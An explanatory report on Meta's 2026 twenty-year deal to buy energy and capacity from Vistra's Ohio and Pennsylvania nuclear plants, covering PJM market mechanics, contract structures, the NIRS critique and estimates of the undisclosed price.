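# Meta's January 2026 agreement to buy power from Vistra's existing nuclear plants

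## The grid, the reactors and the buyer

In January 2026 Meta agreed to buy power for 20 years from nuclear plants that Vistra, a Texas electricity company, owns in Ohio and Pennsylvania. Vistra (2026) put the total at 2,609 megawatts, of which two Ohio reactors can already produce 2,176 and equipment upgrades are to add 433 by 2034. Most of what Meta is buying therefore comes from reactors that were already running before the contract, on the same grid as Meta's Ohio data centers. Whether paying for them changes anything for that grid depends on how reactor owners earn money in this part of the United States and on what Vistra would have done without Meta.

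### Megawatts and megawatt-hours

Megawatts (MW) measure how fast a plant produces electricity, and megawatt-hours (MWh) measure how much it produces. In an example from EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, a generator with 1 MW of capacity produces 1 MWh if it runs at full power for an hour, and 0.5 MWh if it runs at half power. The capacity factor, which links the two units, is the ratio of what a plant generates over some period to what it would have generated at full power throughout.

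Perry, the larger of the two Ohio reactors, has a capacity of 1,268 MW, so it could produce at most 11.1 million MWh over the 8,760 hours in a year. Reactors fall short of their maximum output because operators have to shut them down for refueling and repairs, but they come closer to it than anything else on the grid. NMPP Energy's *Understanding energy capacity and capacity factor* cites EIA averages for 2015 of more than 92 percent of maximum output for nuclear plants and 32.5 percent for large wind projects. At 92 percent, Perry would produce about 10.2 million MWh a year, while a wind farm of the same capacity would produce about 3.6 million at the 2015 average. A contract for 2,176 MW of nuclear power therefore covers far more electricity than one for 2,176 MW of wind. It also covers nights and windless weeks, which matters to a customer whose computers run around the clock.

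### PJM and its two markets

All the plants in the deal feed the grid run by PJM, which covers Washington, DC, and all or part of 13 states, including Ohio and Pennsylvania. PJM owns no power plants. PJM (2026) says it keeps the high-voltage system reliable, directs the operation of the transmission grid, administers a competitive wholesale market and plans new lines. By PJM's count, at the end of 2025 the region had 185,989 MW of generating capacity, used 828 million MWh a year and served more than 67 million people. Perry would supply a little over 1 percent of that electricity, and the two Ohio reactors together about 2 percent.

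Plants in PJM sell two separate products, energy and capacity.

Energy is the electricity itself. According to PJM's *Energy Markets*, PJM sets prices for each hour of the next day in a day-ahead market, then recalculates them every five minutes in a real-time market as conditions change. In both markets, power plant owners submit offers, and PJM accepts the cheapest first until it has enough to meet demand. The most expensive accepted offer sets the price that every running plant receives, leaving aside differences between locations.

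As a hypothetical example, suppose demand in one hour is 3,000 MW. A reactor offers 1,200 MW at $10 per MWh, a modern gas plant offers 1,000 MW at $30, and an older gas plant offers 1,000 MW at $45. PJM takes everything from the first two and 800 MW from the older gas plant, and all three receive $45 per MWh. The reactor's owner collects $54,000 for the hour, although it would have run for $12,000. Penn State's *Locational Marginal Pricing* calls such low-cost plants "inframarginal suppliers" and notes that they can be very profitable. But the margin has to pay for staff, maintenance and new equipment, and its size depends on the gas plants' fuel costs. If cheaper gas let the older plant offer at $25 and the modern plant offer at less, the reactor's owner would collect $30,000 for the same hour.

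The example also shows why a contract has little effect on a reactor's hour-by-hour operation. A reactor's offer is near the bottom of the stack of offers, so as long as the reactor is open and working, it runs in almost every hour, whoever has agreed to pay for its output. A contract can affect the grid more slowly, by influencing whether the owner keeps a plant open, enlarges it or closes it.

Prices also differ from place to place. When heavy use pushes some lines close to their limits, cheap power cannot reach every customer, and PJM has to run more expensive plants nearer to the demand. PJM's *Locational Marginal Pricing* compares the resulting price to a taxi fare, which goes up in heavy traffic. A generator receives the price at its own point on the grid, and a customer's supplier pays the price at the customer's point. Carroll (2012) wrote in *Real-Time LMP*, PJM's training material,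 that these prices follow "how energy actually flows, NOT contract paths". Vistra confirmed that the plants' output would keep going to the grid for all users, so Meta's agreement does not send Perry's electricity to Meta's computers.

Capacity, the other product, is a commitment to be able to produce power when the grid needs it. It is paid for separately because peak demand far exceeds average demand. PJM's 828 million MWh a year average roughly 95,000 MW, while PJM lists peak demand at 165,563 MW. Tens of thousands of megawatts of generating capacity therefore stand idle much of the time, but the region still needs them on the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings. PJM's *Capacity Market (RPM)* compares them to the parking spaces a shopping mall builds for Black Friday. A plant that runs only a few hundred hours a year may never recover its costs from energy sales. Economists call the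 shortfall "missing money". Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a study for New Jersey's utility regulator, describe the market's two central purposes as covering this shortfall and securing enough supply for the forecast peak plus a reserve.

PJM buys this commitment at auction, normally three years ahead and for one year at a time. PJM's *Markets* says that recent auctions have run on a compressed schedule and that the usual lead time is planned to return in May 2027. Plants that win receive a payment for each megawatt for each day of that year. In return, they must deliver during emergencies or pay a penalty. Old plants receive the payment as well as new ones, so a reactor that runs all year collects it on top of its energy revenue. Electricity suppliers must hold enough capacity for their customers' demand plus a reserve. They can own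 it, buy it at the auction, pay customers to cut their use, or buy it from a plant's owner under contract. Capacity can therefore be sold privately, and Meta is buying it from Vistra along with the energy.

### Merchant plants and long-term contracts

For most of the twentieth century, a single utility usually owned the plants and the wires in its territory, and regulators set customers' rates to cover the cost of both. In the 1990s, federal and state policymakers separated generation from the wires in much of the country and let independent companies compete to sell power. A merchant plant relies on what it earns in that market, without regulated rates to cover its costs. All four reactors in the Vistra deal are at merchant plants.

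The owner of a merchant reactor keeps the profit in good years and bears the loss in bad ones. The reactor's costs hardly change, since it needs nearly the same staff, security and maintenance whatever electricity sells for, but its revenue varies widely. Energy prices follow the price of gas, and the capacity price rose about ninefold between the auctions for 2024/2025 and 2025/2026. Even a high price may not justify investing, because each auction fixes the price for only one year and new equipment takes many years to pay for itself. Lahvis and colleagues conclude that one-year prices alone are not enough to attract the investment that new capacity requires. They write mainly about new power plants, but a company deciding whether to spend heavily on an old reactor faces much the same difficulty.

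A power purchase agreement (PPA) is one way to limit exposure to swings in power prices. The buyer commits to take a plant's output for a long period, often at a fixed price or one that rises on a set schedule. This gives the seller revenue it can plan on and borrow against, and protects the buyer from very high prices. In exchange, the seller gives up the chance to profit from those high prices, and the buyer gives up the chance to benefit from very low ones. The buyer can usually also claim the clean power as its own if the contract includes the right to do so.

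In one common form, the contract for differences, the plant keeps selling into the market and the two parties settle the difference between the market price and an agreed price. Suppose the agreed price is $70 per MWh, again an invented figure. In an hour when the market price is $45, the buyer pays the seller another $25. When it is $90, the seller pays the buyer $20. The seller ends up with $70 either way, and the physical flow of power doesn't change. New Jersey used this design in a 2011 program to get new plants built, with capacity prices fixed for 15 years. It is not public whether Meta and Vistra use it, and CBS News reported on the day of the announcement that the companies had disclosed no financial terms.

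Vistra's case for the agreement rests on this kind of certainty. Its chief executive, Jim Burke, said Meta's commitment gave the company what it needed to invest in the plants and increase their output. Vistra had every reason to say this about a contract it had just signed. The claim is at least plausible for new equipment that Vistra had yet to order, but harder to assess for reactors that were already making money in a market with high prices.

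### The four reactors

The deal involves four reactors at three sites. Vistra agreed to buy them in 2023. It says that three years earlier, under previous ownership, they had been "on a path to retirement."

| Reactor | Type | Electric capacity | Licensed heat output | Location | First operating license |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry | Boiling water (General Electric) | 1,268 MW | 3,758 MW | Perry, Ohio, on Lake Erie northeast of Cleveland | 1986 |
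| Davis-Besse | Pressurized water (Babcock & Wilcox) | 908 MW | 2,817 MW | Oak Harbor, Ohio, on Lake Erie east of Toledo | 1977 |
| Beaver Valley 1 | Pressurized water (Westinghouse) | 1,872 MW with unit 2 | 2,900 MW | Shippingport, Pennsylvania, northwest of Pittsburgh | 1976 |
| Beaver Valley 2 | Pressurized water (Westinghouse) | 1,872 MW with unit 1 | 2,900 MW | Shippingport, Pennsylvania | 1987 |

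The electric capacities come from Vistra. The reactor types, heat outputs and license years come from the unit pages of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors: *Perry Nuclear Power Plant, Unit 1*, *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station, Unit 1*, *Beaver Valley Power Station, Unit 1* and *Beaver Valley Power Station, Unit 2*. A reactor can begin commercial operation somewhat after it is licensed. Perry, for instance, began in 1987, according to the trade news service NucNet.

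In a boiling water reactor, the water around the fuel turns to steam and drives the turbine directly. In a pressurized water reactor, high pressure keeps that water liquid, and its heat makes steam in a second circuit. The NRC's license limits how much heat a reactor may produce. Both types turn about a third of their heat into electricity, which is why the two columns of megawatts differ so much.

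Published figures for electric capacity vary slightly. NucNet lists Perry at 1,240 MW, while Vistra lists it at 1,268 MW. Such differences arise partly because plants have separate summer and winter ratings, and sources do not always state which they use. A plant can usually produce more in winter because colder cooling water makes it more efficient.

### Meta in Ohio

Meta broke ground on its first data center in New Albany, a suburb of Columbus, in 2017, according to Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects. In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the site would house Prometheus, a cluster of computers for training and running AI models, due to come online in 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Will Build Gigawatt-Size Data Centers*, 2025). *Inside Prometheus* (2026), by Meta engineers Lee, Bayani and colleagues, reports that by October 2026 Meta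 had finished the first phase and used it to train its Muse models. The cluster then held hundreds of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, and Meta was working toward about one million.

Meta calls Prometheus "gigawatt-scale", but it had not reached one gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW, in the autumn of 2026. *Meta Prometheus*, an estimate by the research group Epoch AI based on satellite images, regulatory filings and chip data, puts the working computer equipment at 471 MW at the end of August and projects 1,022 MW by the third quarter of 2028. Both figures exclude cooling.

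Part of this demand does not fall on PJM, because Meta has housed some of the cluster in large weatherproof tents that run on gas plants next door. The pipeline company Williams is building two of these plants, of 200 MW each, under a ten-year agreement with Meta, and Epoch AI expects a third in 2028. On Epoch AI's timeline, the tents would provide a little under half of the cluster's computing power once it reaches full size. Other buildings on the campus draw from the grid, and Cleanview thinks Meta will probably connect the gas-powered ones eventually.

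The Vistra contract is large by comparison. The existing output of Perry and Davis-Besse alone is about twice the computing load that Epoch AI projects for all of Prometheus, and roughly four times the load outside the tents. Some news coverage described the nuclear power as being for Prometheus. Meta (2026) said more loosely that the projects would deliver power "to the grids that support our operations", including Prometheus. ESG Dive reported that when Meta first sought nuclear power, a company spokesperson likewise said the projects would support its data centers in general rather than particular sites.

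Meta had begun its search on 3 December 2024, when it announced a request for proposals from nuclear developers. *Accelerating the Next Wave of Nuclear to Power AI Innovation* (Meta, 2024) set a target of 1 to 4 GW of new nuclear capacity in the United States, with deliveries starting in the early 2030s. Meta wanted developers who could build several units of the same design, hoping repetition would lower costs. It said it needed to join nuclear projects earlier than wind or solar projects because nuclear ones take longer and require more capital.

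Thirteen months later, Meta presented the Vistra contract and agreements to support new reactors by the developers TerraPower and Oklo as results of that process. The request had been for new capacity in the 2030s. Vistra could offer deliveries from late 2026 because Perry and Davis-Besse could already produce five-sixths of the megawatts it sold.

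## What Meta bought

The fullest public account of the sale is Vistra's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), which the company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on the day of the announcement. American companies use Form 8-K to tell investors about important events between regular reports. Apart from standard warnings, Vistra's is about a page long and summarizes the contracts without reproducing them.

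Vistra describes 20-year "power purchase agreements" but doesn't say how many there are. Meta is buying the energy and capacity that Perry and Davis-Besse can produce today, plus the extra energy and capacity that Vistra expects from uprates at all three plants. An uprate is a licensed change that lets an existing reactor produce more power.

### Volumes by plant

| Plant | Output before the deal (MW) | Meta's purchase from that output (MW) | Meta's purchase from uprates (MW) | Meta's total (MW) |
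|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry | 1,268 | 1,268 | 213 | 1,481 |
| Davis-Besse | 908 | 908 | 80 | 988 |
| Beaver Valley | 1,872 | 0 | 140 | 140 |
| All three | 4,048 | 2,176 | 433 | 2,609 |

If the reactors run at 92 percent of their maximum, the 2,176 MW of existing output comes to about 17.5 million MWh a year. The uprates would add about 3.5 million.

Nuclear Newswire's *The Meta-Vistra deal* (2026) reports that the deal covers more than 2,600 MW of electricity from three plants. From one of them, Beaver Valley, Meta bought 140 MW that the plant cannot produce yet. It bought none of the 1,872 MW that Beaver Valley already produces, which is 46 percent of what the three plants could generate when the companies signed. Vistra remains free to sell that output in PJM's markets or to another customer.

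Because Meta is buying only the uprates at Beaver Valley, the contract also needs a rule for dividing the plant's output. The added power comes from the same reactors and generators as the old, so it can't be metered separately. With the uprates finished, the plant could produce 2,012 MW, and Meta's share would be 7 percent. If the plant produced 1,900 MWh in an hour, Meta would get about 132 MWh if it had a right to 7 percent of all output, but 28 MWh if it had a right only to output above the old 1,872 MW. When one of the two reactors shuts down to refuel, Meta would get about 70 MWh an hour under the first rule and nothing under the second. Vistra does not describe the rule in its filing. Perry and Davis-Besse don't need one, because Meta is buying both the old output and the new.

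Vistra appears not to have found a buyer for the rest of Beaver Valley by early December 2026. On a call with investors on 26 February, its chief executive, Jim Burke, said the company could still contract up to 3.2 GW at Beaver Valley and Comanche Peak, its nuclear plant in Texas. World Nuclear News' *Amazon and Meta agreements boost Vistra nuclear plants* (2026) reports that this included about 200 MW of possible uprates at Comanche Peak. Amazon had already agreed to take 1,200 MW of Comanche Peak's 2,400 MW capacity, which left 1,200 MW. Adding the uprates and all of Beaver Valley's 1,872 MW gives 3,272 MW, close to Burke's total, so all of Beaver Valley's existing output was still on offer in February.

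Vistra was probably still negotiating the sale of this power in November. According to Ethan Ryder's summary of the company's third-quarter results call, strategy chief Stacey Doré described continuing talks with customers about existing nuclear and gas plants.

Ryder (2026), in *Vistra Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*, also reports her remark that the wait for grid connections was slowing the gas projects. On 2 December, Vistra (2026) announced another agreement, with Diamondback Energy and Helix Digital Infrastructure, to power a data center campus, but that campus is in West Texas, on a different grid.

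### Delivery dates

In the 8-K, Vistra expected to start delivering part of the existing output in late 2026 and all of it by the end of 2027. Part of the uprate power would follow by 2031 and the rest by the end of 2034. In February, Burke expected deliveries to begin from Perry in December 2026 and from Davis-Besse in December 2027, according to World Nuclear News. He expected Perry's uprate to come online in 2031 and the other three reactors' uprates to follow, one a year, through 2034.

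On that schedule, Meta's purchase starts at 1,268 MW, rises to 2,176 MW a year later, and stays there until Perry's uprate takes it to 2,389 MW. For more than four years after the first delivery, Meta would therefore be paying only for power the reactors can already produce. The uprate dates are less certain than the others because the uprates are subject to conditions, milestones and termination rights listed in the 8-K's warnings to investors. Meta may not be the only source of money for the uprates. DiGangi (2026), in *DOE intends to loan Vistra $4.2B for nuclear fleet improvements*, reports a federal plan to lend Vistra money for the same 433 MW.

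Perry was running in January 2026, so nothing physical stopped Vistra from starting deliveries at once. Vistra has not explained the wait, but its earlier sales are probably part of the reason. In its February results, Vistra (2026) reported that it had hedged about 100 percent of its expected generation for 2026, 84 percent for 2027 and 58 percent for 2028. Hedging fixes the price of future output in advance. Vistra reports these percentages only for the whole company, not by plant. Still, a company that has already fixed the price of nearly all its output for a year has little of that year's output left to sell to a new customer.

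Under the Amazon contract at Comanche Peak, deliveries begin in late 2027 and grow until 2032 because Amazon plans to build a facility that will use the 1,200 MW. Meta, by contrast, can start buying a whole reactor's output on a single date without waiting for a building, because the reactor keeps supplying the grid and only the payments change.

That also makes it hard for outsiders to tell when deliveries start. One of the companies has to confirm it, and neither appears to have done so by 5 December 2026. The evidence so far is that the plan hasn't been delayed. In February Vistra left the Meta contracts out of its 2027 earnings outlook. By November, Ryder reports, its 2027 forecast included the contract for Perry's operating capacity. Ryder doesn't mention Davis-Besse, but on Burke's dates it would contribute for at most a month of 2027, so its omission isn't a sign of trouble. Vistra's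 fourth-quarter results, which it published in late February last time, should be the first to cover any December deliveries.

### How Meta can buy power that goes to the grid

Vistra says it is selling Meta energy and capacity, and that the plants' electricity will keep going to the grid for all users. These statements can both be true because a sale of electricity on a shared grid determines who pays whom. Perry would physically operate the same way under a contract for physical delivery, a contract for differences or a sale of certificates alone.

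In a "physical" sale within PJM, the seller transfers ownership of the energy at an agreed point on the grid, so even physical delivery doesn't require a wire from the reactor to the customer. The two sides can report the transfer to PJM, which then credits the buyer for that energy. Meta could handle this itself or go through an electricity supplier. Vistra owns several suppliers, including Dynegy Energy Services, which does part of its retail business in PJM, according to Vistra's annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*). Vistra could therefore sell Perry's output to Meta much as it sells electricity to a factory.

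Under a contract for differences, Vistra sells to the market, Meta buys its electricity separately, and the two settle the price gap.

In a certificate-only deal, Vistra sells its energy to the market and Meta buys its electricity separately. Meta receives energy attribute certificates from Vistra, each a tradable record that one MWh came from a given source. Meta can use them to support a claim that its electricity is clean.

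An example with invented prices shows how far these differ. Suppose that in one hour a reactor produces 1,000 MWh and Meta's data centers use the same amount. The market price is $45 per MWh at the reactor and $50 at the data centers because of congested transmission lines. The agreed price for energy is $70 per MWh, and a certificate sold alone costs $15.

- With physical delivery at the reactor, Meta pays Vistra $70,000 and receives PJM's credit of $45,000 for the reactor's energy. It pays $50,000 for the energy its data centers use. Its net cost is $75,000.
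- With a contract for differences, PJM pays Vistra $45,000. Meta pays Vistra the missing $25,000, and it pays $50,000 for its own electricity. Its cost is again $75,000.
- With certificates alone, PJM pays Vistra $45,000 and Meta pays Vistra $15,000. Meta also pays $50,000 for its electricity, so its cost is $65,000.

Now let both market prices rise by $45, to $90 at the reactor and $95 at the data centers.

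| Contract | Vistra's revenue at $45 | Meta's cost at $45 | Vistra's revenue at $90 | Meta's cost at $90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical delivery at the reactor | $70,000 | $75,000 | $70,000 | $75,000 |
| Contract for differences | $70,000 | $75,000 | $70,000 | $75,000 |
| Certificates alone | $60,000 | $65,000 | $105,000 | $110,000 |

The first two contracts have the same financial result, although the payments are structured differently. Fixed-price certificates give Vistra some extra income but leave both companies exposed to market prices.

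The place of delivery determines which company pays for the difference in electricity prices between the reactor and the data centers. In the example, electricity costs more at the data centers, so Meta pays $5,000 more for the hour than Vistra receives. If Vistra had promised delivery at the data centers, it would bear that cost, and Meta would pay $70,000. Perry and Davis-Besse together produce about 17.5 million MWh a year, so a lasting difference of $5 per MWh would cost one of the companies almost $90 million annually.

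Capacity needs a separate arrangement. Vistra could transfer Perry's capacity to whoever supplies Meta's data centers, so that the supplier has to pay for less capacity through PJM's auction. Or Vistra could sell the capacity in the auction and pass the value of PJM's payment on to Meta.

For the first year and a half, Vistra is probably bound by capacity sales it made at auction before signing. In its Form 10-K, Vistra reports taking part in PJM's capacity auctions for every year up to the one ending in May 2028. If it sold Perry's capacity in them, as is likely for a large operating plant, PJM is already counting on Perry for that period. Meta can still receive the financial value of that capacity, but the contract doesn't give PJM any more capacity.

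### Is Meta only buying a green label?

The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), which campaigns against nuclear power, thinks Meta is in effect buying certificates. It bases this on Meta's earlier contract with another power company, Constellation, for the Clinton reactor in Illinois. Clinton has been receiving more than $90 million a year from electricity customers through a state program that requires utilities to buy "zero-emissions credits" from it. The program ends in May 2027, and Meta's contract begins in June. According to NIRS, Constellation will keep selling Clinton's electricity in the wholesale market, while Meta takes over paying for the credits and draws its power from the grid like anyone else.

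NIRS sees the same arrangement in Ohio. It cites Vistra's statement that the electricity will continue to go to the grid for all users. It is also puzzled by the purchase of capacity, because Vistra already sells its plants' capacity in PJM's auction. It concludes that Meta will buy ordinary grid power and pay Vistra a subsidy "on the side" for permission to call that power clean.

Vistra's statement about the grid doesn't support this conclusion over the alternatives, because Perry's electricity would also go to the grid under physical delivery or a contract for differences. The statement does rule out a private line carrying the reactor's whole output to Meta.

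Besides selling capacity in PJM's auction, Vistra reports in its Form 10-K that it trades capacity directly with other companies in PJM, including electricity suppliers and other owners of power plants. If Vistra sells Perry's capacity in the auction, it can still agree to pass the proceeds to Meta.

The wording of the 8-K counts against NIRS more directly. Vistra describes the existing output of both Ohio plants as "energy and capacity" and the additions at all three plants as "uprate energy and capacity." A certificate is neither energy nor capacity. If Meta were getting only certificates, Vistra would have misdescribed one of its largest contracts to investors in a document that its chief financial officer signed, which can get a company into serious legal trouble. Vistra had no obvious reason to take that risk, because it could have said it was selling certificates.

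So the certificate reading is probably wrong as an account of what Meta bought. The filing doesn't establish that Meta is taking physical delivery, though. Vistra writes that it has agreed to "supply" Meta, which suggests delivery, but companies often say loosely that they are buying energy when they have signed a contract for differences. If that is what Meta has, NIRS's description of the payments would be fairly accurate in some hours. In the hypothetical hour above, with a market price of $45 at the reactor, Meta buys $50,000 of electricity from the grid and separately sends Vistra another $25,000. But when the price at the reactor rises to $90, Vistra sends Meta $20,000, which wouldn't happen if Meta were subsidizing a green label.

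NIRS is right that Meta's data centers will draw the same mix of electricity as their neighbors on the grid, regardless of the contract. Whether Meta can still fairly call its electricity clean depends on carbon accounting rules and on what the contract causes Vistra to do. Even a contract that is fully a purchase of energy might not justify the claim.

### What the companies have not disclosed

Vistra estimates in its 8-K how much the contracts will add to its cash flow, but doesn't disclose the price. It also doesn't say whether the price is fixed or rises over time, or whether Meta pays a different price for the uprates than for existing output. Charging more for the uprates would make some sense, since they require new investment and the existing output does not.

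The settlement method is also missing, as is the point on the grid where Vistra must deliver the energy or measure its price. Physical delivery and a contract for differences can have the same financial result, so the choice between them matters less than the delivery point, which determines who pays when the lines between the reactors and the data centers are congested.

The filing doesn't mention certificates. Meta probably receives them, because Vistra calls the product "carbon-free power" and a company with Meta's interest in clean energy would normally insist on them. If Meta doesn't receive them, Vistra could sell them to another buyer, who could claim the same megawatt-hours as clean.

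Outsiders also don't know which company bears the extra cost of replacement power when a reactor isn't running. Perry and Davis-Besse each shut down for refueling every 24 months, in spring or autumn when demand is low, and any reactor can also stop unexpectedly. Under a "unit-contingent" contract, Meta would pay only for what the reactor produced and would buy the missing electricity at the market price. Under a "firm" contract, Vistra would have to make up the shortfall. Suppose Perry fails during a cold spell when the market price is $300 per MWh, and the agreed price is again $70. Under a firm contract for 1,000 MWh an hour, Vistra would lose $230 per MWh, or $230,000 an hour. Under a unit-contingent contract, Meta would bear that extra cost. Vistra owns enough other plants to offer a firm contract but would presumably charge more for it, so outsiders would need to know which kind Meta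 has to judge whether it paid a lot or a little. They also don't know which company is liable for PJM's penalties if a reactor fails in an emergency.

Finally, it isn't clear when the 20 years begin and end. If a single term covers everything and starts with Perry in December 2026, it ends in December 2046, and an uprate that comes online at the end of 2034 would serve Meta for only 12 years. If each delivery has its own 20-year term, Meta buys Perry's existing output until 2046, Davis-Besse's until 2047, and the last uprate's until 2054. Burke told investors in February that Vistra's nuclear contracts would provide financial backing for decades and support running the PJM plants into the 2050s and 2060s. That fits separate terms a little better, though he could equally have meant that the contracts would pay for license extensions that let the plants run after the contracts end. Either way,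 Davis-Besse needs a new license to complete its part of the sale, because its present one expires in 2037, less than ten years after its deliveries are due to begin.

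## What the contract is probably worth

Vistra and Meta have kept the price secret, but Vistra disclosed enough in its 8-K to estimate how much the contracts should add to its earnings. Vistra probably earns $25 to $31 per MWh more on existing output than it would have without the contracts, and the uprates should earn it about $77 to $108 for each new MWh. These figures are earnings, not prices. Estimating the price of the existing output requires guessing what Vistra would have earned without Meta, and reasonable guesses give something like $75 to $100 per MWh for energy and capacity together.

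### From cash flow to dollars per MWh

Vistra gives the gain as a percentage of its "adjusted free cash flow before growth". Vistra (2026) defined this in its February results as cash from operations minus maintenance spending, adjusted for items such as the deposits it posts to back its trades. "Before growth" means before subtracting spending on expansion, including the uprates.

The percentages refer to Vistra's 2026 guidance, the forecast it gives investors. Two months before the deal, Vistra (2025) had set that at $3.925 billion to $4.725 billion, with a midpoint of $4.325 billion. Once deliveries reach their full level, Vistra expects the existing output to add 8 to 10 percent to this and the uprates another 5 to 7 percent.

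EBITDA, or earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization, is roughly revenue minus running costs. Vistra's adjusted version also leaves out, among other things, gains and losses on hedges that have yet to settle. Vistra expects about 80 percent of the EBITDA that the contracts add to become free cash flow, and this ratio can be used to convert cash back to earnings. The proportion for the whole company was 61 percent in 2025. A higher proportion makes sense for the contracts because a better price for the same electricity doesn't raise Vistra's interest payments or maintenance bills.

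At the low end, 8 percent of $4.325 billion is $346 million of extra cash a year from existing output. Dividing by 0.8 gives $433 million of extra EBITDA. At 92 percent of their maximum output, Perry and Davis-Besse produce 17.5 million MWh a year, so the extra EBITDA is just under $25 per MWh. The same steps give the other figures.

| | Existing output | Uprates |
|---|---|---|
| Addition to 2026 cash flow guidance | 8–10% | 5–7% |
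| Added cash flow per year | $346–433 million | $216–303 million |
| Added EBITDA per year | $433–541 million | $270–378 million |
| Electricity per year | 17.5 million MWh | 3.5 million MWh |
| Added EBITDA per MWh | $25–31 | $77–108 |

Together, the contracts would add $703 million to $919 million of EBITDA a year. *vistra rallies on 20 year meta nuclear pact*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle News, puts the total at about $800 million, close to the middle of that range. That figure may well come from the same percentages, in which case it confirms only the arithmetic.

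### Why the uprate figure is so much higher

Without Meta, Vistra would still have sold whatever power Perry and Davis-Besse produced. Its gain on existing output is therefore what Meta pays minus the revenue Vistra would have earned anyway (the baseline). Running costs don't affect this gain because they are the same in both cases.

The uprates don't exist yet, so there are no earlier sales to subtract. Vistra's gain from them is what Meta pays for their output minus the extra cost of running the plants at higher power, which is mostly fuel.

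Suppose Meta pays $85 per MWh for all the power, Vistra would have earned $57 per MWh from the existing output, and the uprates cost an extra $5 per MWh to run. Vistra then gains $28 on each existing MWh and $80 on each new one. Both gains fall within the ranges in the table even though the price is the same, so the gap between the ranges isn't evidence that Meta pays more for the uprates.

Another reading is that Vistra had already counted on building the uprates and selling their output at market prices. The $77 to $108 would then come on top of the market price. If that price is $50 to $60, Meta would be paying roughly $130 to $170 per MWh for output from old reactors, which seems unlikely.

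The $77 to $108 is also not all profit, because Vistra has to pay for the uprates out of it. A planned federal loan of up to $4.2 billion may cover part of the cost, though Patel (2026), in *Vistra in Line for $4.2B DOE Loan Package to Uprate Nuclear Plants*, describes it as conditional. In the 8-K, Vistra says it expects the uprates to meet or beat its target of a "mid-teens levered return", which means about 15 percent a year on the company's own money, with borrowing covering the rest of the cost. The spending in this calculation includes some work to extend the plants' lives that Vistra expected to do anyway. If the forecast is right, Meta's payments for the uprate output are enough on their own to make the uprates a good investment for Vistra.

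### What could make the estimate wrong

The biggest problem is that Vistra doesn't say what baseline it compared the contracts with. It may have used forward prices, at which traders buy and sell power for delivery in later years. Vistra based its separate outlook for 2027 on market prices from 31 October 2025, and it could have valued the Meta contracts in a similar way. If so, $25 to $31 is the premium over forward prices at the time the companies signed.

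Vistra may instead have compared the contracts with what the two plants were due to earn in 2026. It had hedged nearly all of that year's output, presumably some of it at older, lower prices. The $25 to $31 would then include an increase that Vistra would have collected anyway once those hedges ran out, and Meta's premium over the market would be smaller. It is also unclear whether the baseline includes the federal tax credit for existing reactors, which shrinks as their revenue rises.

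Several of the other inputs are uncertain too, though they matter less:

- Vistra doesn't say that its percentages apply to the midpoint of the guidance. Applying the lower percentages to the bottom of the guidance range and the higher ones to the top gives $22 to $34 for existing output and $70 to $118 for uprates.
- The 80 percent is a weighted average, so the two parts of the deal may convert to cash at different rates. If the uprates convert at 90 percent, they add $69 to $96 of EBITDA per MWh, and the figure for existing output goes up by about $2.
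- If the reactors run at 95 percent of their maximum, both estimates fall by about 3 percent.

Inflation matters more for the uprates, since the last of them is due in 2034. If Vistra's figures are in 2035 dollars and inflation averages 2 percent, $77 to $108 is worth about $65 to $91 in 2026 dollars. Vistra also describes only the point of full delivery, so little can be inferred about the rest of the 20 years. If Meta pays a flat $85, that payment would be worth about $57 by the end at 2 percent inflation. Vistra does much better if the price rises every year.

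Vistra's percentages from January refer to its older forecast range for 2026 cash flow. In November 2026, Ryder reports, Vistra narrowed that range to between $4.3 billion and $4.7 billion. Applying the January percentages to the new midpoint of $4.5 billion would make the gains look about 4 percent too large.

Vistra's forecasts for 2027 offer a rough check. In February, leaving out Meta, Vistra expected the midpoint for adjusted EBITDA to be between $7.4 billion and $7.8 billion. By November its forecast was $7.7 billion to $8.5 billion, including the contract for Perry's existing output, so the middle of the range had risen by about $500 million. If the estimate above is right, Perry's contract should account for $250 million to $315 million of that. The increase is compatible with the estimate but can't confirm it, because Vistra had also bought about 5,500 MW of power plants from Cogentrix,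 and forward prices had risen in PJM and fallen in Texas.

### From the gain to a price

Adding the gain on existing output to different baselines gives the price Meta would be paying.

| If Vistra would otherwise have earned | Meta's price is about |
|---|---|
| $50 per MWh | $75–81 |
| $60 per MWh | $85–91 |
| $70 per MWh | $95–101 |

The forward price of PJM power in January 2026 would be the best guide to which row is right, but Vistra doesn't give the one it used. A forward price for energy would also need adjusting, because Meta is buying capacity as well. For example, a capacity payment of $300 per MW per day comes to about $14 per MWh for a reactor with a 92 percent capacity factor. Comparing Meta's price with a forward price for energy alone would overstate the premium by that much.

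The investment bank Jefferies valued Meta's June 2025 contract for the Clinton reactor at around $70 per MWh. According to the trade news site Utility Dive, Jefferies thought this was about $20 more than a plant in Illinois would earn from energy and capacity from 2028, which implies market revenue of about $50. This is a rough guide to the baseline for the Ohio reactors, because Clinton isn't in PJM and Jefferies made its estimate seven months before the Vistra deal. Market revenue of $50 to $70 seems a fair range for the Ohio reactors, and it leads to a price of about $75 to $100.

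The uprates suggest a similar price. If Meta pays the same price for all the power, that price has to be $77 to $108 per MWh plus a few dollars for fuel. If it pays more for power from the uprates, the price for existing output is lower. At $85 per MWh, Meta would pay about $1.5 billion a year for the existing output.

### Higher estimates from analysts

Published estimates from the day of the announcement are higher. Energy Connects' *Meta Signs Multi-Gigawatt Nuclear Deals for AI Data Centers*, a Bloomberg story, cites a Jefferies note that Meta may be paying at least $100 per MWh. That figure combines the Vistra contracts with Meta's agreements with Oklo and TerraPower, whose unbuilt reactors will probably produce more expensive power. Those two agreements could cover about 4,000 MW, against Vistra's 2,609 MW. If Meta paid Vistra $85 per MWh and Oklo and TerraPower $110, the average weighted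 by megawatts would be about $100. The Jefferies estimate is consistent with a price well below $100 for Perry and Davis-Besse, though it doesn't rule out a higher one.

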